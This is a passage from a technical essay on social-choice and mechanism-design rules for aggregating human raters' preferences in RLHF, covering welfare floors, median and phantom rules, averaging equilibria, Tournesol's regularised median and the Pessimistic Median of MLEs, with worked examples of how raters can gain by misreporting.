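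The proof assumes that the program learns every reported preference perfectly, and it leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original system. It also compares only policies that always give the same answer. If the rule can mix the two answers, it gives the detailed one with probability 4/7 after the lie. Rater 1 then gets 9/14 (about 0.64), which is still a gain, but a smaller one. Rater 2 falls from 0.5 to about 0.43.

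As in the compromise example, rater 1 reports the true value of their favourite answer and gives a falsely low rating to the answer that suits both raters. They do this by claiming to dislike warmth, a feature they don't care about, so the lie doesn't hurt them elsewhere in the example. In a real system, the lie would also affect other answers, which might matter to the rater.

### Welfare floors

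Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a less extreme form of protection, which they call harm-bounded alignment. The developer sets a floor for each rater's utility and then maximises summed welfare among the policies that respect every floor. Zero utility is defined as what a rater would get if the system chose between answers at random, so a floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than that. Setting the floor at the highest level that all raters can reach at once gives the max-min rule.

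A floor on raters' welfare provably works like extra weight. If a rater would be above the floor anyway, their weight stays the same. If they would otherwise fall below it, the result is the same as if the developer had raised their weight by a suitable amount and maximised summed welfare without a floor.

Suppose a system answers medical and legal questions, and each type has a setting from −1 to 1. At 1 the system always answers as a 90% majority of raters wants, at 0 it does so half the time, and at −1 it never does. Each majority rater gains 3 units of utility per point on the medical setting and 1 per point on the legal one. Each rater in the 10% minority loses 1 unit per point on the medical setting but gains 0.5 per point on the legal one. Without a floor, both settings are 1, and each minority rater has a utility of −0.5.

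A floor of zero lowers the medical setting to 0.5, so the system follows the majority on 75% of medical questions. Minority raters rise to 0, majority raters fall from 4 to 2.5, and the overall average falls from 3.55 to 2.25. Weights alone would produce this result only if the minority held 75% of the total, the share at which its weighted losses on medical questions balance the majority's weighted gains. Protecting a tenth of the raters can therefore require giving them most of the weight when the majority cares more about the disputed question.

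Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the recorded choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared language model answers. They fitted a set of preferences to each annotator and calculated everyone's utility under different rules. Ordinary RLHF, a random dictatorship and maximising summed welfare all left some people worse off than random choice. The floors prevented this but lowered mean welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Their theory implies that each further rise in the floor lowers mean welfare by at least as much as an equal rise before it.

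Most of this loss was due to the few people for whom the floor was binding. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. The same pattern appeared when the floor instead limited each person's loss to 5% of their best possible result.

Some of these people may be in the worst-off group only because of noise in the estimates. The annotators averaged 57 comparisons each, and the model described their preferences along 15 dimensions. The researchers randomly split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much that person's participation affected the others. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. A rule that responds to the lowest few of 2,387 utility estimates is likely to select some people whose utility has been underestimated.

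### Whether floors invite the same lie

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not analyse misreporting under welfare floors. Their proof for random dictatorship requires weights that do not depend on the reports, but a binding floor adds weight that does. This suggests that floors give people an incentive to tell the same lie as max-min rules do. The example with medical and legal questions supports this inference.

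Suppose one minority rater claims to gain only 0.2 per point on the legal setting instead of 0.5. The legal benefit now seems too small to offset a medical setting of 0.5, so the rule lowers the medical setting to 0.2. The rater's true utility rises from 0 to 0.3, while each majority rater's falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Because the floor covers every individual, one liar is enough to lower the setting, however large the panel is. This fits the finding that a few people accounted for most of the downside, although nothing suggests that those annotators were lying.

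With a negative floor, raters can also gain by exaggerating how much everything matters to them. Suppose the developer guarantees that nobody will fall below −0.2, and a rater whose floor is binding doubles all their reported utilities. The rule then keeps the doubled figure at or above −0.2, so the true one stays at or above −0.1. A floor of zero removes this gain, because doubling zero changes nothing. So does a floor set as a percentage of each rater's best possible result, because doubling the reports also doubles the floor. Neither floor stops a rater from understating what they gain on legal questions.

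A developer could remove the incentive to look worse off by calculating the protective weights from an earlier panel and keeping them fixed. But this would no longer guarantee the floor, because the new raters might need more protection than the earlier ones did. Raters could also still gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel, because the rule would still maximise a weighted sum of reported utilities.

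## Averages and medians on a single scale

When the decision is a single setting on a scale, the developer can ask each rater which setting they like best instead of how much they value each outcome. What a minority gets then depends on how the developer combines the answers.

### Why the median is strategyproof

A rater has single-peaked preferences if they have one favourite setting and like other settings less the further those settings are from it in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with first discussing such preferences in 1948 and showing that the median is strategyproof.

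A rater can't bring the median closer to the score they want by misreporting. Suppose a rater who wants 2 reports it truthfully and the median is 8. Any other report up to 8 leaves the median where it is, and a report above 8 either leaves it there or moves it further from 2. The same argument works in reverse for a rater who wants more than the median, and a rater who wants exactly the median already has it.

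A group can't manipulate the median to benefit all its members either. It can lower the median only if at least one member who wants the median or higher reports a value below it, and that member ends up worse off. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) note in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* that every strategyproof rule has this property in their single-scale model.

The proof fails if preferences are not single-peaked. A rater might like a chatbot that refuses medical questions, tolerate one that answers them fully, and dislike vague half-answers most. If an honest report would leave the median at 5, this rater could gain by reporting the end of the scale they like second best.

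On the five-rater panel, where two raters want a caution setting of 2 and three want 8, the median is 8. The two minority ratings don't pull it below 8, and a minority of 49% on a larger panel wouldn't either.

### What averaging does when everyone exaggerates

If all five raters report their preferred extreme, the panel's average is 6 instead of 5.6. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing only their own report. The majority raters want a higher setting but are already reporting the maximum, and the minority raters want a lower one but are already reporting the minimum.

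Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, show that averaging has only one equilibrium outcome when preferences are single-peaked. Raters who want a higher outcome report the top of the scale, and those who want a lower one report the bottom. Only a rater whose favourite is the outcome itself may report something in between. For example, if five raters on a scale from 0 to 10 want 9, 8, 4.5, 2 and 1, the first two report 10 and the last two report 0. The middle rater reports 2.5, which brings the average to 4.5.

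With equal weights, the equilibrium is the median of the raters' true favourites taken together with fixed points that divide the scale into as many equal parts as there are raters. For five raters, the fixed points are 2, 4, 6 and 8, because these are the averages that result when one, two, three or four raters report 10 and the rest report 0. If the raters' true favourites are 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8, the median of all nine numbers is 6.

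The minority therefore does slightly worse than under honest averaging but much better than under the median. In a 2003 manuscript of the article, Renault and Trannoy define a minority as protected if switching from majority rule to averaging moves the outcome towards the one its median member prefers, without going past it. The panel's minority is protected in this sense, because it wants a setting of 2 and the switch moves the setting from 8 to 6.

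Averaging can also hurt a minority. Suppose the five raters want 10, 9, 8, 7 and 3. The median is 8, but the equilibrium under averaging is 7, which is worse for the two raters who want 9 and 10. With equal weights, averaging pulls the outcome towards the middle of the scale, so it helps a minority only if the minority wants the outcome to move that way.

The ends of the scale therefore affect the result. If the developer extends the top from 10 to 20, the majority raters can exaggerate further and get exactly 8. If the developer limits reports to between 0 and 9, the equilibrium falls to 5.4. Renault and Trannoy consider using such caps and floors to adjust how much protection a minority gets, but acknowledge the ethical drawback of ruling out some outcomes even when everyone wants them. With a cap of 9, a panel that unanimously wanted 10 could not get it.

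### Medians with fixed extra points

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask voters with single-peaked preferences only for their favourite outcome. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof and efficient and treats voters alike, it selects the median of the voters' reports and some fixed extra ballots. A rule is efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Economists now call the fixed ballots phantoms, and there must be fewer of them than voters.

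The median is still strategyproof with phantoms added, because a phantom works like a report that nobody can change. Where the developer places the phantoms can greatly affect the result, as the panel shows.

| Positions of the four phantoms | Setting on the panel | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 8 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Takes the lowest report |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Chooses 5 unless all reports lie on one side of it |
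| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 | Gives each side influence that grows with its size |

With all four phantoms at 5, no rater can end up more than 5 points from their favourite, and this welfare floor gives raters no reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. A max-min rule also chooses 5 on this panel, but a minority rater who reports 0 instead of 2 changes the max-min result without changing the phantom rule's. When raters are closer together, however, the phantom rule can leave the worst-off rater further from their favourite than max-min does. If favourites range from 6 to 10, max-min picks 8, leaving nobody more than 2 points away, while the phantom rule picks 6 and leaves someone 4 points away.

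No phantom rule responds to how strongly raters feel. Aziz and colleagues cite an earlier result that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences can use only the raters' favourites. A minority that cares three times as much as the majority therefore gets the same setting as it would if its preferences were mild.

### The uniform phantom rule

The last row of the table is the uniform phantom rule, which spaces the phantoms evenly along the scale. Adding two more at 0 and 10 would not change the result, since they cancel out. The rule gives a setting of 6, the same as the equilibrium under averaging, and Aziz and colleagues prove that the two always agree. With this rule, a developer gets the same result from truthful reports as averaging would produce if every rater exaggerated optimally.

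They also prove that it is the only rule with all three of these properties:

- It is strategyproof.
- If all raters want the same setting, it chooses that setting.
- If every rater wants one end of the scale or the other, the setting divides the scale in proportion to their numbers. With three raters at 10 and two at 0, it must be 6.

The theorem applies to rules that choose a single setting, without randomness, on a scale with fixed ends. It assumes raters' preferences are single-peaked and symmetric, so a rater who wants 5 likes 3 and 7 equally.

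The first two properties and proportionality together imply that the rule treats raters alike and is a median with phantoms. If three of five raters want 10 and two want 0, any such median equals the third-lowest phantom. Proportionality requires the result to be 6, so that phantom must be at 6. The same argument with one, two or four raters at 10 shows that the other phantoms must be at 2, 4 and 8.

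The rule also limits how far raters who share a favourite can be from the outcome, and the limit tightens as their group grows. Two raters out of five can be at most 6 points away, and three out of five at most 4. On the panel, the ordinary median also meets this limit, because 8 is exactly 6 points from 2. If the minority wanted 0 and the majority wanted 10, the median would break the limit by leaving the minority 10 points away.

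On a single scale, then, a developer can have both proportional influence and strategyproofness, but summed welfare is lower. If each rater's utility is 1 at their favourite and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 10 points, the panel's total is 3.8 at the median and 3.6 under the uniform phantom rule. For a very large panel, the rule does worst when a minority of about 29% is at the opposite end of the scale from everyone else. It then loses about 17% of the highest possible total. Aziz and colleagues show that no proportional rule has a better worst case, even if it isn't strategyproof, so in this sense the loss comes from proportionality rather than strategyproofness.

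The rule can also give a minority more than a proportional share when views are close together. If four raters want 0 and one wants 1, the rule chooses 1, which leaves four people a point away from what they want in order to satisfy one. Exact proportionality holds only when every rater wants one end of the scale or the other.

The same method works when a declared group gets extra weight. If each minority report on the panel counts 1.5 times, averaging gives 5.0 when everyone exaggerates, because each side holds half the weight. The developer can get the same result from truthful reports by spacing the phantoms according to cumulative weight instead of the number of raters. Raters then gain nothing by exaggerating, but they can still gain by falsely claiming to belong to the group.

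### How people vote in experiments

The equilibrium under averaging assumes that both sides exaggerate as much as they can. If the panel's majority raters report 10 but its minority raters honestly report 2, the average is 6.8, compared with 6 when both sides exaggerate fully. Under the uniform phantom rule, the setting is 6 whether or not the minority exaggerates. Averaging therefore puts a minority at a disadvantage if its members are less strategic than the majority.

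In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) tested this with 120 participants in groups of five. Each group repeatedly divided 100 units of money among three projects. They assigned every participant a favourite division and paid them more the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the average, and the other half used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and rescales the amounts to add up to 100. In some rounds participants knew only their own favourite, and in others they knew everyone's.

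Under averaging, participants largely voted for extremes when that was clearly the best strategy, but they played the equilibrium less often when it was hard to work out. None of the 288 group results under averaging matched what honest votes would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 (13.5%) under the normalised median. The share under the normalised median rose to 24% when participants knew each other's favourites.

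The normalised median produced more honest votes than the average, but fewer than expected from theory. Participants who couldn't change the result often misreported anyway, since it did them no harm. In two of the four sets of favourites, one participant could have got exactly the result they wanted by carefully calculating a misreport, but nobody managed to do so.

The normalised median also led to significantly higher summed welfare. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the favourites to give both rules the same predicted equilibrium, so the difference reflects how people voted under each rule. This is a reason to prefer median-like rules even where averaging has the same predicted outcome. However, the groups were small, and the participants were dividing money rather than judging a chatbot.

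Results from simpler votes are similar. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) assigned participants preferences and had them choose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. Puppe and Rollmann found extreme voting, which they describe as consistent with this and other experiments on a single scale.

A common compromise is to discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, found in theory and experiments that voters still exaggerated unless the trimming was very heavy. Trimming also moved the outcome closer to the median voter's favourite. If every rater on the panel exaggerates and the developer discards one report from each end, the remaining reports are 0, 10 and 10, which average 6.67. Discarding two from each end leaves only the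 median, which is 8 when raters are truthful. On this panel, trimming weakens the minority's protection before it removes the incentive to exaggerate.

### More than one setting

A developer choosing both a caution setting and a length setting can take a separate median for each, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' Pessimistic Median of MLEs takes medians of fitted reward parameters. Separate medians remain strategyproof if each rater's preference about one setting doesn't depend on the other. But a rater might want long answers only when the system is cautious. Aziz and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Kim Border and James Jordan that, when preferences can depend on each other this way, no rule can be strategyproof, treat raters alike and respect unanimous wishes all at once. Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this applies to rules that don't use chance.

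The geometric median extends the median to several settings at once. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. Each report pulls on this point with the same force at any distance, so a rater can't pull harder by moving their report further out, but they can still gain by changing the direction of the pull.

Suppose three raters want caution and length settings of (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 8). If all three report truthfully, the geometric median is about (8.2, 1.9). If the third rater instead reports (8.6, 8), the median moves to about (7.4, 2.4), and its distance from that rater's true preference falls from 6.33 to 6.21. The gain is small and requires precise knowledge of the other reports. But the geometric median does little for minorities, because it chooses any point that more than half the raters want.

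Dividing a budget creates another difficulty, because the shares must add up to the whole. Suppose a developer is dividing training examples among three topics. Two of five raters want all the examples to be on topic A, two want them all on B, and one wants them all on C. The median share for every topic is 0, so using the median for each topic allocates nothing. Rescaling the medians to add up to the whole can't help here, because they are all 0. In cases where rescaling does produce a valid budget, it can reward misreporting, as in the experiment.

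Averaging always produces a valid budget, but Rollmann shows in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that it guarantees a unique and efficient equilibrium only when there is a single quantity to choose. With three projects, there can be several equilibria, and in some of them it is possible to make a voter better off without hurting anyone else.

Rupert Freeman and colleagues addressed the budget problem with moving phantoms. In one version, a panel of five has six phantoms for every topic, at 0, t, 2t, 3t, 4t and 5t, each capped at 100%. The program raises t from 0 until the topics' medians add up to the full budget. In the example, the medians are 2t for A, 2t for B and t for C, so the program stops when t reaches 20%. The topics get 40%, 40% and 20%, which matches the raters' shares.

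Moving-phantom mechanisms are strategyproof if each rater cares only about the total amount by which the budget departs from their favourite division. This condition is restrictive because it excludes a rater who minds losing a percentage point from safety examples more than losing one from poetry.

### Limiting influence on Tournesol

*Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform of the same name where contributors compare pairs of videos on several quality criteria, using a slider to show which video is better and by how much. An algorithm turns each contributor's comparisons into a score for each video, then combines the contributors' scores into a global score.

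An ordinary median is a poor way to combine scores when few people have rated a video. If only one contributor has rated it, the median is whatever that person reported. The platform's researchers developed rules that limit how much one contributor can change a score. One of these is a regularised median, which chooses the global score s that minimises

s² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between s and the contributors' scores

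The first term pulls the result towards 0, and L limits how far one contributor can move it. *Solidago* (2022), which describes Tournesol's scoring system, sets L to 0.1. If a single contributor gives a video a score of 5, the global score is 0.1. Ten contributors who give it that score raise the global score to 1, and fifty raise it to 5.

The regularised median is a median with phantoms spaced 2L apart and symmetric about 0. If the caution panel's scores are measured from the middle of the scale and L is 1, the phantoms are at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the result is again 6. The regularised median is therefore strategyproof for contributors who have single-peaked preferences and report their scores directly. On Tournesol, contributors report comparisons and the algorithm computes the scores from them, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the whole process.

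Limiting each contributor's influence also does not necessarily protect a minority. When L is fixed, the phantoms spread out as more people take part, and the result approaches the ordinary median. If 300 contributors give a video a score of 3 and 200 give it −3, the regularised median with L at 0.1 is 3, the majority's preferred score. To keep the result proportional, the developer would have to reduce L as the number of contributors grows.

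## Summed welfare and the Pessimistic Median of MLEs

On a single scale, each rater can report a favourite setting, but preference learning usually involves many features, and the developer has to infer what raters want from their choices between answers. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues studied how misreporting affects summed welfare under these conditions and adapted the median to them.

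### The model

There are k raters, and every answer has d measurable features, such as accuracy or humour. A rater's preferences are a list of d numbers, θ, giving the value the rater places on one unit of each feature. The rater's score for an answer is the sum of each feature's amount times its value.

The developer gives each rater a fixed set of n pairs of answers. An honest rater chooses within each pair with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from their true θ. A rater who misreports answers every comparison from a false θ. This definition leaves out lies that no single θ could produce, such as reversing the answer to one particular pair. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude these because a rater who changes answers one by one may only be correcting random slips.

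Raters care about how the trained system behaves, so a rater's utility is the average score they would give its answers. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility across the panel, which is also the one with the highest summed welfare. The model assumes that the panel represents the population the system is meant to serve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training on pooled judgements from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences, and making the rule strategyproof would not change that.

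### How one rater can ruin a sum

Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates each rater's θ and then maximises summed welfare, with some allowance for estimation error. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the welfare the method would otherwise achieve, even with unlimited data.

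Suppose four raters value only accuracy and a fifth values only humour, each at 1 per unit. The system can give an accurate answer with 9 units of accuracy, or a stiff one with 10 units of formality, which nobody values, and 0.1 units of humour. The developer caps the value a rater can report for any feature at 4 per unit.

| | Accurate answer | Stiff answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four majority raters, total value | 36 | 0 |
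| Dissenter's true value | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dissenter's value after misreporting | 0 | 40 |
| Total with truthful reports | 36 | 0.1 |
| Total after the misreport | 36 | 40 |

The dissenter claims to value formality at 4 per unit and humour not at all. The stiff answer wins, summed welfare falls from 36 to 0.1, and the dissenter gains only 0.1. To tell this lie, the dissenter has to favour formal answers consistently. If two answers differ only by half a unit of formality, the dissenter has to pick the more formal one 88% of the time, compared with 50% when honest.

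The example works only because the majority raters have weak preferences compared with the strongest the developer will accept. If each valued accuracy at the maximum of 4, the accurate answer would total 144 and the lie would fail. In the general proof, each majority rater's preference is only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the maximum. On a panel of 1,001, one liar could therefore claim to care a thousand times as much as anyone else does.

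In the proof, the loss is almost B × L, where B is the maximum strength of a rater's preferences and L is the largest total amount of features an answer can have. But this is a sum over all raters, and the paper defines welfare as an average. The average loss is therefore closer to B × L divided by k, the number of raters. This average shrinks as raters are added, but the share of welfare lost can still approach 100%.

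A developer can block this particular lie by rescaling every rater's values to the same overall strength. This discards information about who cares most, and it does not make the rule strategyproof. In a two-rater example from the same paper, a rater can still gain by misreporting after rescaling.

### The limit of 1/k

Removing every incentive to misreport can also greatly reduce summed welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible summed welfare in the worst case. That is 20% for five raters and 1% for a hundred, and more data does not raise this limit.

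The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so a list of feature values can express any ranking of the candidates. A voter's first choice is worth 1, the second slightly less than 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. If it doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either always follows one fixed rater or only ever chooses between the same two answers.

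A rule that follows one rater and a rule limited to two answers both do badly in some elections. Suppose the first rule follows rater 1, who ranks A first and B second, while the other four raters rank B first and A last. The rule picks A, which is worth 1 in total, while B is worth about 5. The second rule fails when all five raters agree that two other answers are the best, because the answer it picks is then worth close to zero in total.

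The main text discusses only these two kinds of rule, but the appendix extends the proof to lotteries, including lotteries among raters. In its example, each rater has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. With five raters, the second choice is worth 4.95 in total. A random dictatorship never picks it and achieves a total of about 1. Drawing a pair of answers by lot doesn't help either, because the proof allows so many possible second choices that at least one will hardly ever be in the pair.

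The March 2025 preprint's extension to lotteries has gaps. The preprint cites a theorem by Gibbard as showing that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and choices from fixed pairs. A counterexample is a rule that draws one rater and then tosses a coin between that rater's two highest-ranked answers. It is not such a mixture, yet no rater can gain by lying. In the five-rater example, it picks the shared answer half the time, for an expected total of about 3, well above the supposed limit of 1.

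A different example, where every rater has two private favourites ahead of the shared answer, deals with this rule because the coin toss never picks the shared answer and the total falls back to about 1. A second gap is harder to close because the proof assigns one fixed set of values to each ranking, but whether a rater gains from a lottery can depend on how strongly they prefer one answer to another. The 1/k limit is therefore secure for methods that don't use chance, and plausible but not fully proven for those that do.

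The limit describes the worst case, and many panels are far from it. If 60 raters prefer one answer, 40 prefer another, and all care equally, a random dictatorship achieves 87% of the highest summed welfare. When no rater values any answer below zero, a random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the highest summed welfare, because the rater drawn gets their best available outcome.

### How the algorithm works

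Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting the trade-offs the system can face. They assume that the average amounts of each feature that different policies can produce form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the range available for any other.

Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of values that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.)

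1. Fit a separate θ to each rater's choices.
2. Build a confidence set around each fitted θ, containing all the lists of values that are reasonably consistent with that rater's choices.
3. Take one list from each rater's confidence set and find the median value of each feature. Considering every possible combination of lists gives a set of possible medians.
4. Find the lowest score that any of these possible medians would give to each policy, and choose the policy for which this lowest score is highest.

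Suppose the system's level of humour can vary from −1 to 1, and five raters value it at 1, 1, 0.3, −2 and −2 per unit. If the estimates are nearly exact, the median is 0.3 and the algorithm sets humour to 1. If each estimate could be off by 0.5 in either direction, the median could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Either raising or lowering humour could then be harmful, so the algorithm leaves it at 0.

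With exact estimates, only the sign of each median matters. The system gives as much of a feature as it can if the median is positive, and as little as it can if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature between more and less, and since the features don't constrain each other, a rater can treat each vote separately. Someone who wants more humour can therefore never gain by reporting a dislike of it.

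Estimation error brings back a small incentive to exaggerate. In the example with an error of 0.5, the rater who values humour at 0.3 could report 1. The median would then be at least 0.5, humour would rise from 0 to 1, and the rater would gain 0.3. The raters who really value humour at 1 can't gain this way, because even the low end of their estimates is positive. The gain is therefore limited to raters whose preference about a feature is too weak for the data to show reliably whether it is positive or negative.

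### The two guarantees

The first guarantee limits what rater i can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report:

gain ≤ c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It grows with the number of features and shrinks slowly as each rater makes more comparisons, since halving it takes four times as many. With 15 features and 60 comparisons per rater, for example, √(d/n) is 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 6,000 comparisons per rater.

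The constant c can also be large. It includes a factor of about 22 if the highest score an answer can get is 3, and about 150 if it is 5. When raters feel strongly, they pick the same answer nearly every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is. These figures are upper limits. Actual gains may be far smaller, and the March 2025 preprint contains no experiments to show how large they would be in practice.

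The coverage number κᵢ measures how well rater i's comparisons test the features that different policies would use. If none of the pairs a rater sees differ in humour, we can't learn from their choices how they value it, and the bound is useless. Guarantees for ordinary preference learning usually need the data to cover only the best policy, but this one needs coverage of every policy because a false report could push the system towards any of them. κᵢ depends only on the pairs, so a rater can't change it by answering differently, but the developer can improve it by choosing better comparisons.

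The second guarantee limits how far average utility falls below its highest possible level when everyone is truthful:

shortfall ≤ c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* is the coverage number of the best policy for the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the panel grows. The second is the loss from estimation error, and it rises with the number of raters, k. If the panel doubles, each person has to provide four times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing. The factor of k remains even when all raters have identical preferences. The proof adds up every rater's estimation error, but the median of a single feature can't move by more than the largest individual error, so the factor may be an artefact of the proof.

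Both guarantees extend to conversations of several turns, in which raters compare whole exchanges instead of single answers.

### Where the median and the average disagree

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with enough raters and comparisons, the algorithm converges to the policy with the highest summed welfare. The preprint's proof treats the raters' values as random draws from a population and relies on a lemma that their median approaches their average as the panel grows. The lemma is true if the population is symmetric, with equally strong preferences on both sides, but false in general.

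Suppose 60% of a population values humour at 1 per unit and 40% values it at −2. The median is 1 on any large representative panel, so the algorithm sets humour to its maximum. Average utility is then −0.2, while the lowest level of humour would give 0.2. This shortfall of 0.4 remains however many people the developer recruits. The convergence result therefore needs an extra assumption, such as symmetry, that rules out a minority with much stronger preferences than the majority.

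The same problem affects a further result, which concerns raters who choose a weakly dominant strategy. This is a way of reporting that is at least as good for the rater as any other, whatever the rest of the panel does. Such a rater never reverses the sign of a preference but may overstate its strength. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the second guarantee still holds, and argue that this exaggeration can never lower summed welfare.

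The five-rater example contradicts the last claim. When the rater who values humour at 0.3 exaggerates, humour rises from 0 to 1 and summed welfare falls from 0 to −1.7. The two raters who strongly dislike humour lose 2 units each, while the other three gain 2.3 in total. Exaggeration is harmless, or even helpful, when the median and the average have the same sign, but here their signs differ, and the cautious setting of 0 happened to protect the minority.

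### When features depend on each other

The box assumption is demanding because, with 15 features, the system must be able to produce all 32,768 combinations of highest and lowest levels. A chatbot can't give an answer that is both as short and as detailed as possible, or one that both refuses a request and carries it out.

The election problems behind the 1/k limit violate the assumption too. Each answer there has its own feature, so giving one answer more often means giving the others less often. The algorithm can therefore do better than the limit without contradicting the theorem, but not when the system must choose one answer from a short list.

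To see what can go wrong, take the two answers from the max-min example. The balanced answer has half a unit each of detail and warmth, and the detailed answer has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Suppose three raters have these values, and the developer knows every reported value exactly.

| | Value of detail | Value of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
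| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The balanced answer scores 0.55 under the median values and the detailed one scores 0.525, so the system gives the balanced answer. Rater 1 prefers the detailed answer, which they value at 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the balanced one. If rater 1 claims not to value warmth, the median for warmth drops to 0, the balanced answer's score falls to 0.35, and the detailed answer wins. The misreport works because the system can't add warmth without giving up detail, so a rater who wants both can gain by hiding the preference they care about less.

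The model also has trouble with moderate preferences. A rater who assigns a positive value to caution wants as much of it as possible. If the three raters who want a caution setting of 8 report that they value caution positively, the algorithm sets it to 10, which is higher than anyone wants. The developer could represent a favourite setting of 8 by adding the square of the caution level as a second feature. But a level and its square can't vary independently, so this would break the box assumption. (The usual penalty for drifting from the original system might keep the setting below 10, but the model doesn't include it.)

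### What a minority gets

Under this algorithm, a minority gets its way only on features where it belongs to the majority. Raters who are outvoted on humour may be on the winning side on length, so people who side with different groups on different features can do fairly well. A group of 40% that disagrees with everyone else about every feature gets nothing, however strongly its members feel.

Even a majority of the panel can lose this way. Suppose there are three features, and raters value each at either 1 or −1. Two raters like all three features, while each of the other three likes a different one and dislikes the rest. Every feature then has three supporters out of five, so the algorithm sets them all to 1. The first two raters each get a utility of 3, while the other three each get −1 and would have preferred the lowest level of every feature.

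Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between "incentive alignment", which means getting raters to report truthfully, and "policy alignment", which means maximising summed welfare. Maximising summed welfare is not the same as honouring plural views. On the caution panel, summed welfare was highest at the majority's setting when everyone cared equally, so a policy that gave the minority a proportional share would score worse. An and Du make the related claim that pluralistic methods in general change the structure of the electorate but do not by themselves fix the faults of the rule that combines its votes.

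The theorem therefore doesn't show that protecting minorities conflicts with strategyproofness, but some of the loss it identifies would matter on any view of fairness. In the lottery example, a random dictatorship gives each of the five raters about 0.2 on average, while the shared second choice would give each of them 0.99, so even whoever holds the least popular view is worse off under the dictatorship.

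If the box assumption holds, a developer can also give minorities a proportional share without giving raters a reason to misreport. The developer sets each feature according to the share of raters who want more of it, instead of taking a median. In the humour example, three want more and two want less, so the level is 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1. A rater can only push the level in the direction they report, so apart from estimation error, nobody gains by lying. Summed welfare is −0.34, compared with −1.7 when the median sets humour to 1. The majority therefore decides every feature outright because the developer uses the median, not because the method is strategyproof.

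A random dictatorship would produce the same average level of humour, since the drawn rater wants 1 in 60% of cases and −1 in 40%. When raters report their values directly, it is strategyproof without the box assumption. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from this case, setting aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy comparisons, which the Pessimistic Median of MLEs was designed to handle. They characterise the strategyproof rules for combining reported linear preferences, with random dictatorship as their main example.

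## Answering in proportion to raters' views

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs fits a separate list of values to each rater, whereas ordinary training fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices. With that single model, how the developer turns the fitted scores into answers determines whether a minority gets its proportional share of the answers and whether raters benefit from lying.

### Pooled feedback and false low rankings

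Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled reward models rank answers as the Borda count does, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. When the model's scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted total of wins against its rivals equals its actual total. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. The Borda count also ranks answers by total wins, because it gives an answer one point for every rival that a rater places below it. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often.

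Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. The table shows the Borda scores when everyone is truthful, when the two minority raters falsely put A last, and when the majority responds by putting B last.

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Minority reports B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Minority reports B, C, A and majority reports A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

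If the developer always gives the top-scoring answer, the minority's lie changes the result from A to B. Both minority raters have to lie, because a single false ranking only produces a tie. When both lie, the reward model scores B about 0.3 points above A, even though three of the five raters still say A is better. With β, the strength of training, at 10 and all three answers equally likely at the start, the lie raises the system's chance of giving B from 2% to 95%.

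The majority can win back the result by lying too. But C, which all five raters like least, then finishes only one point behind the winner.

### Drawing a rater by lot

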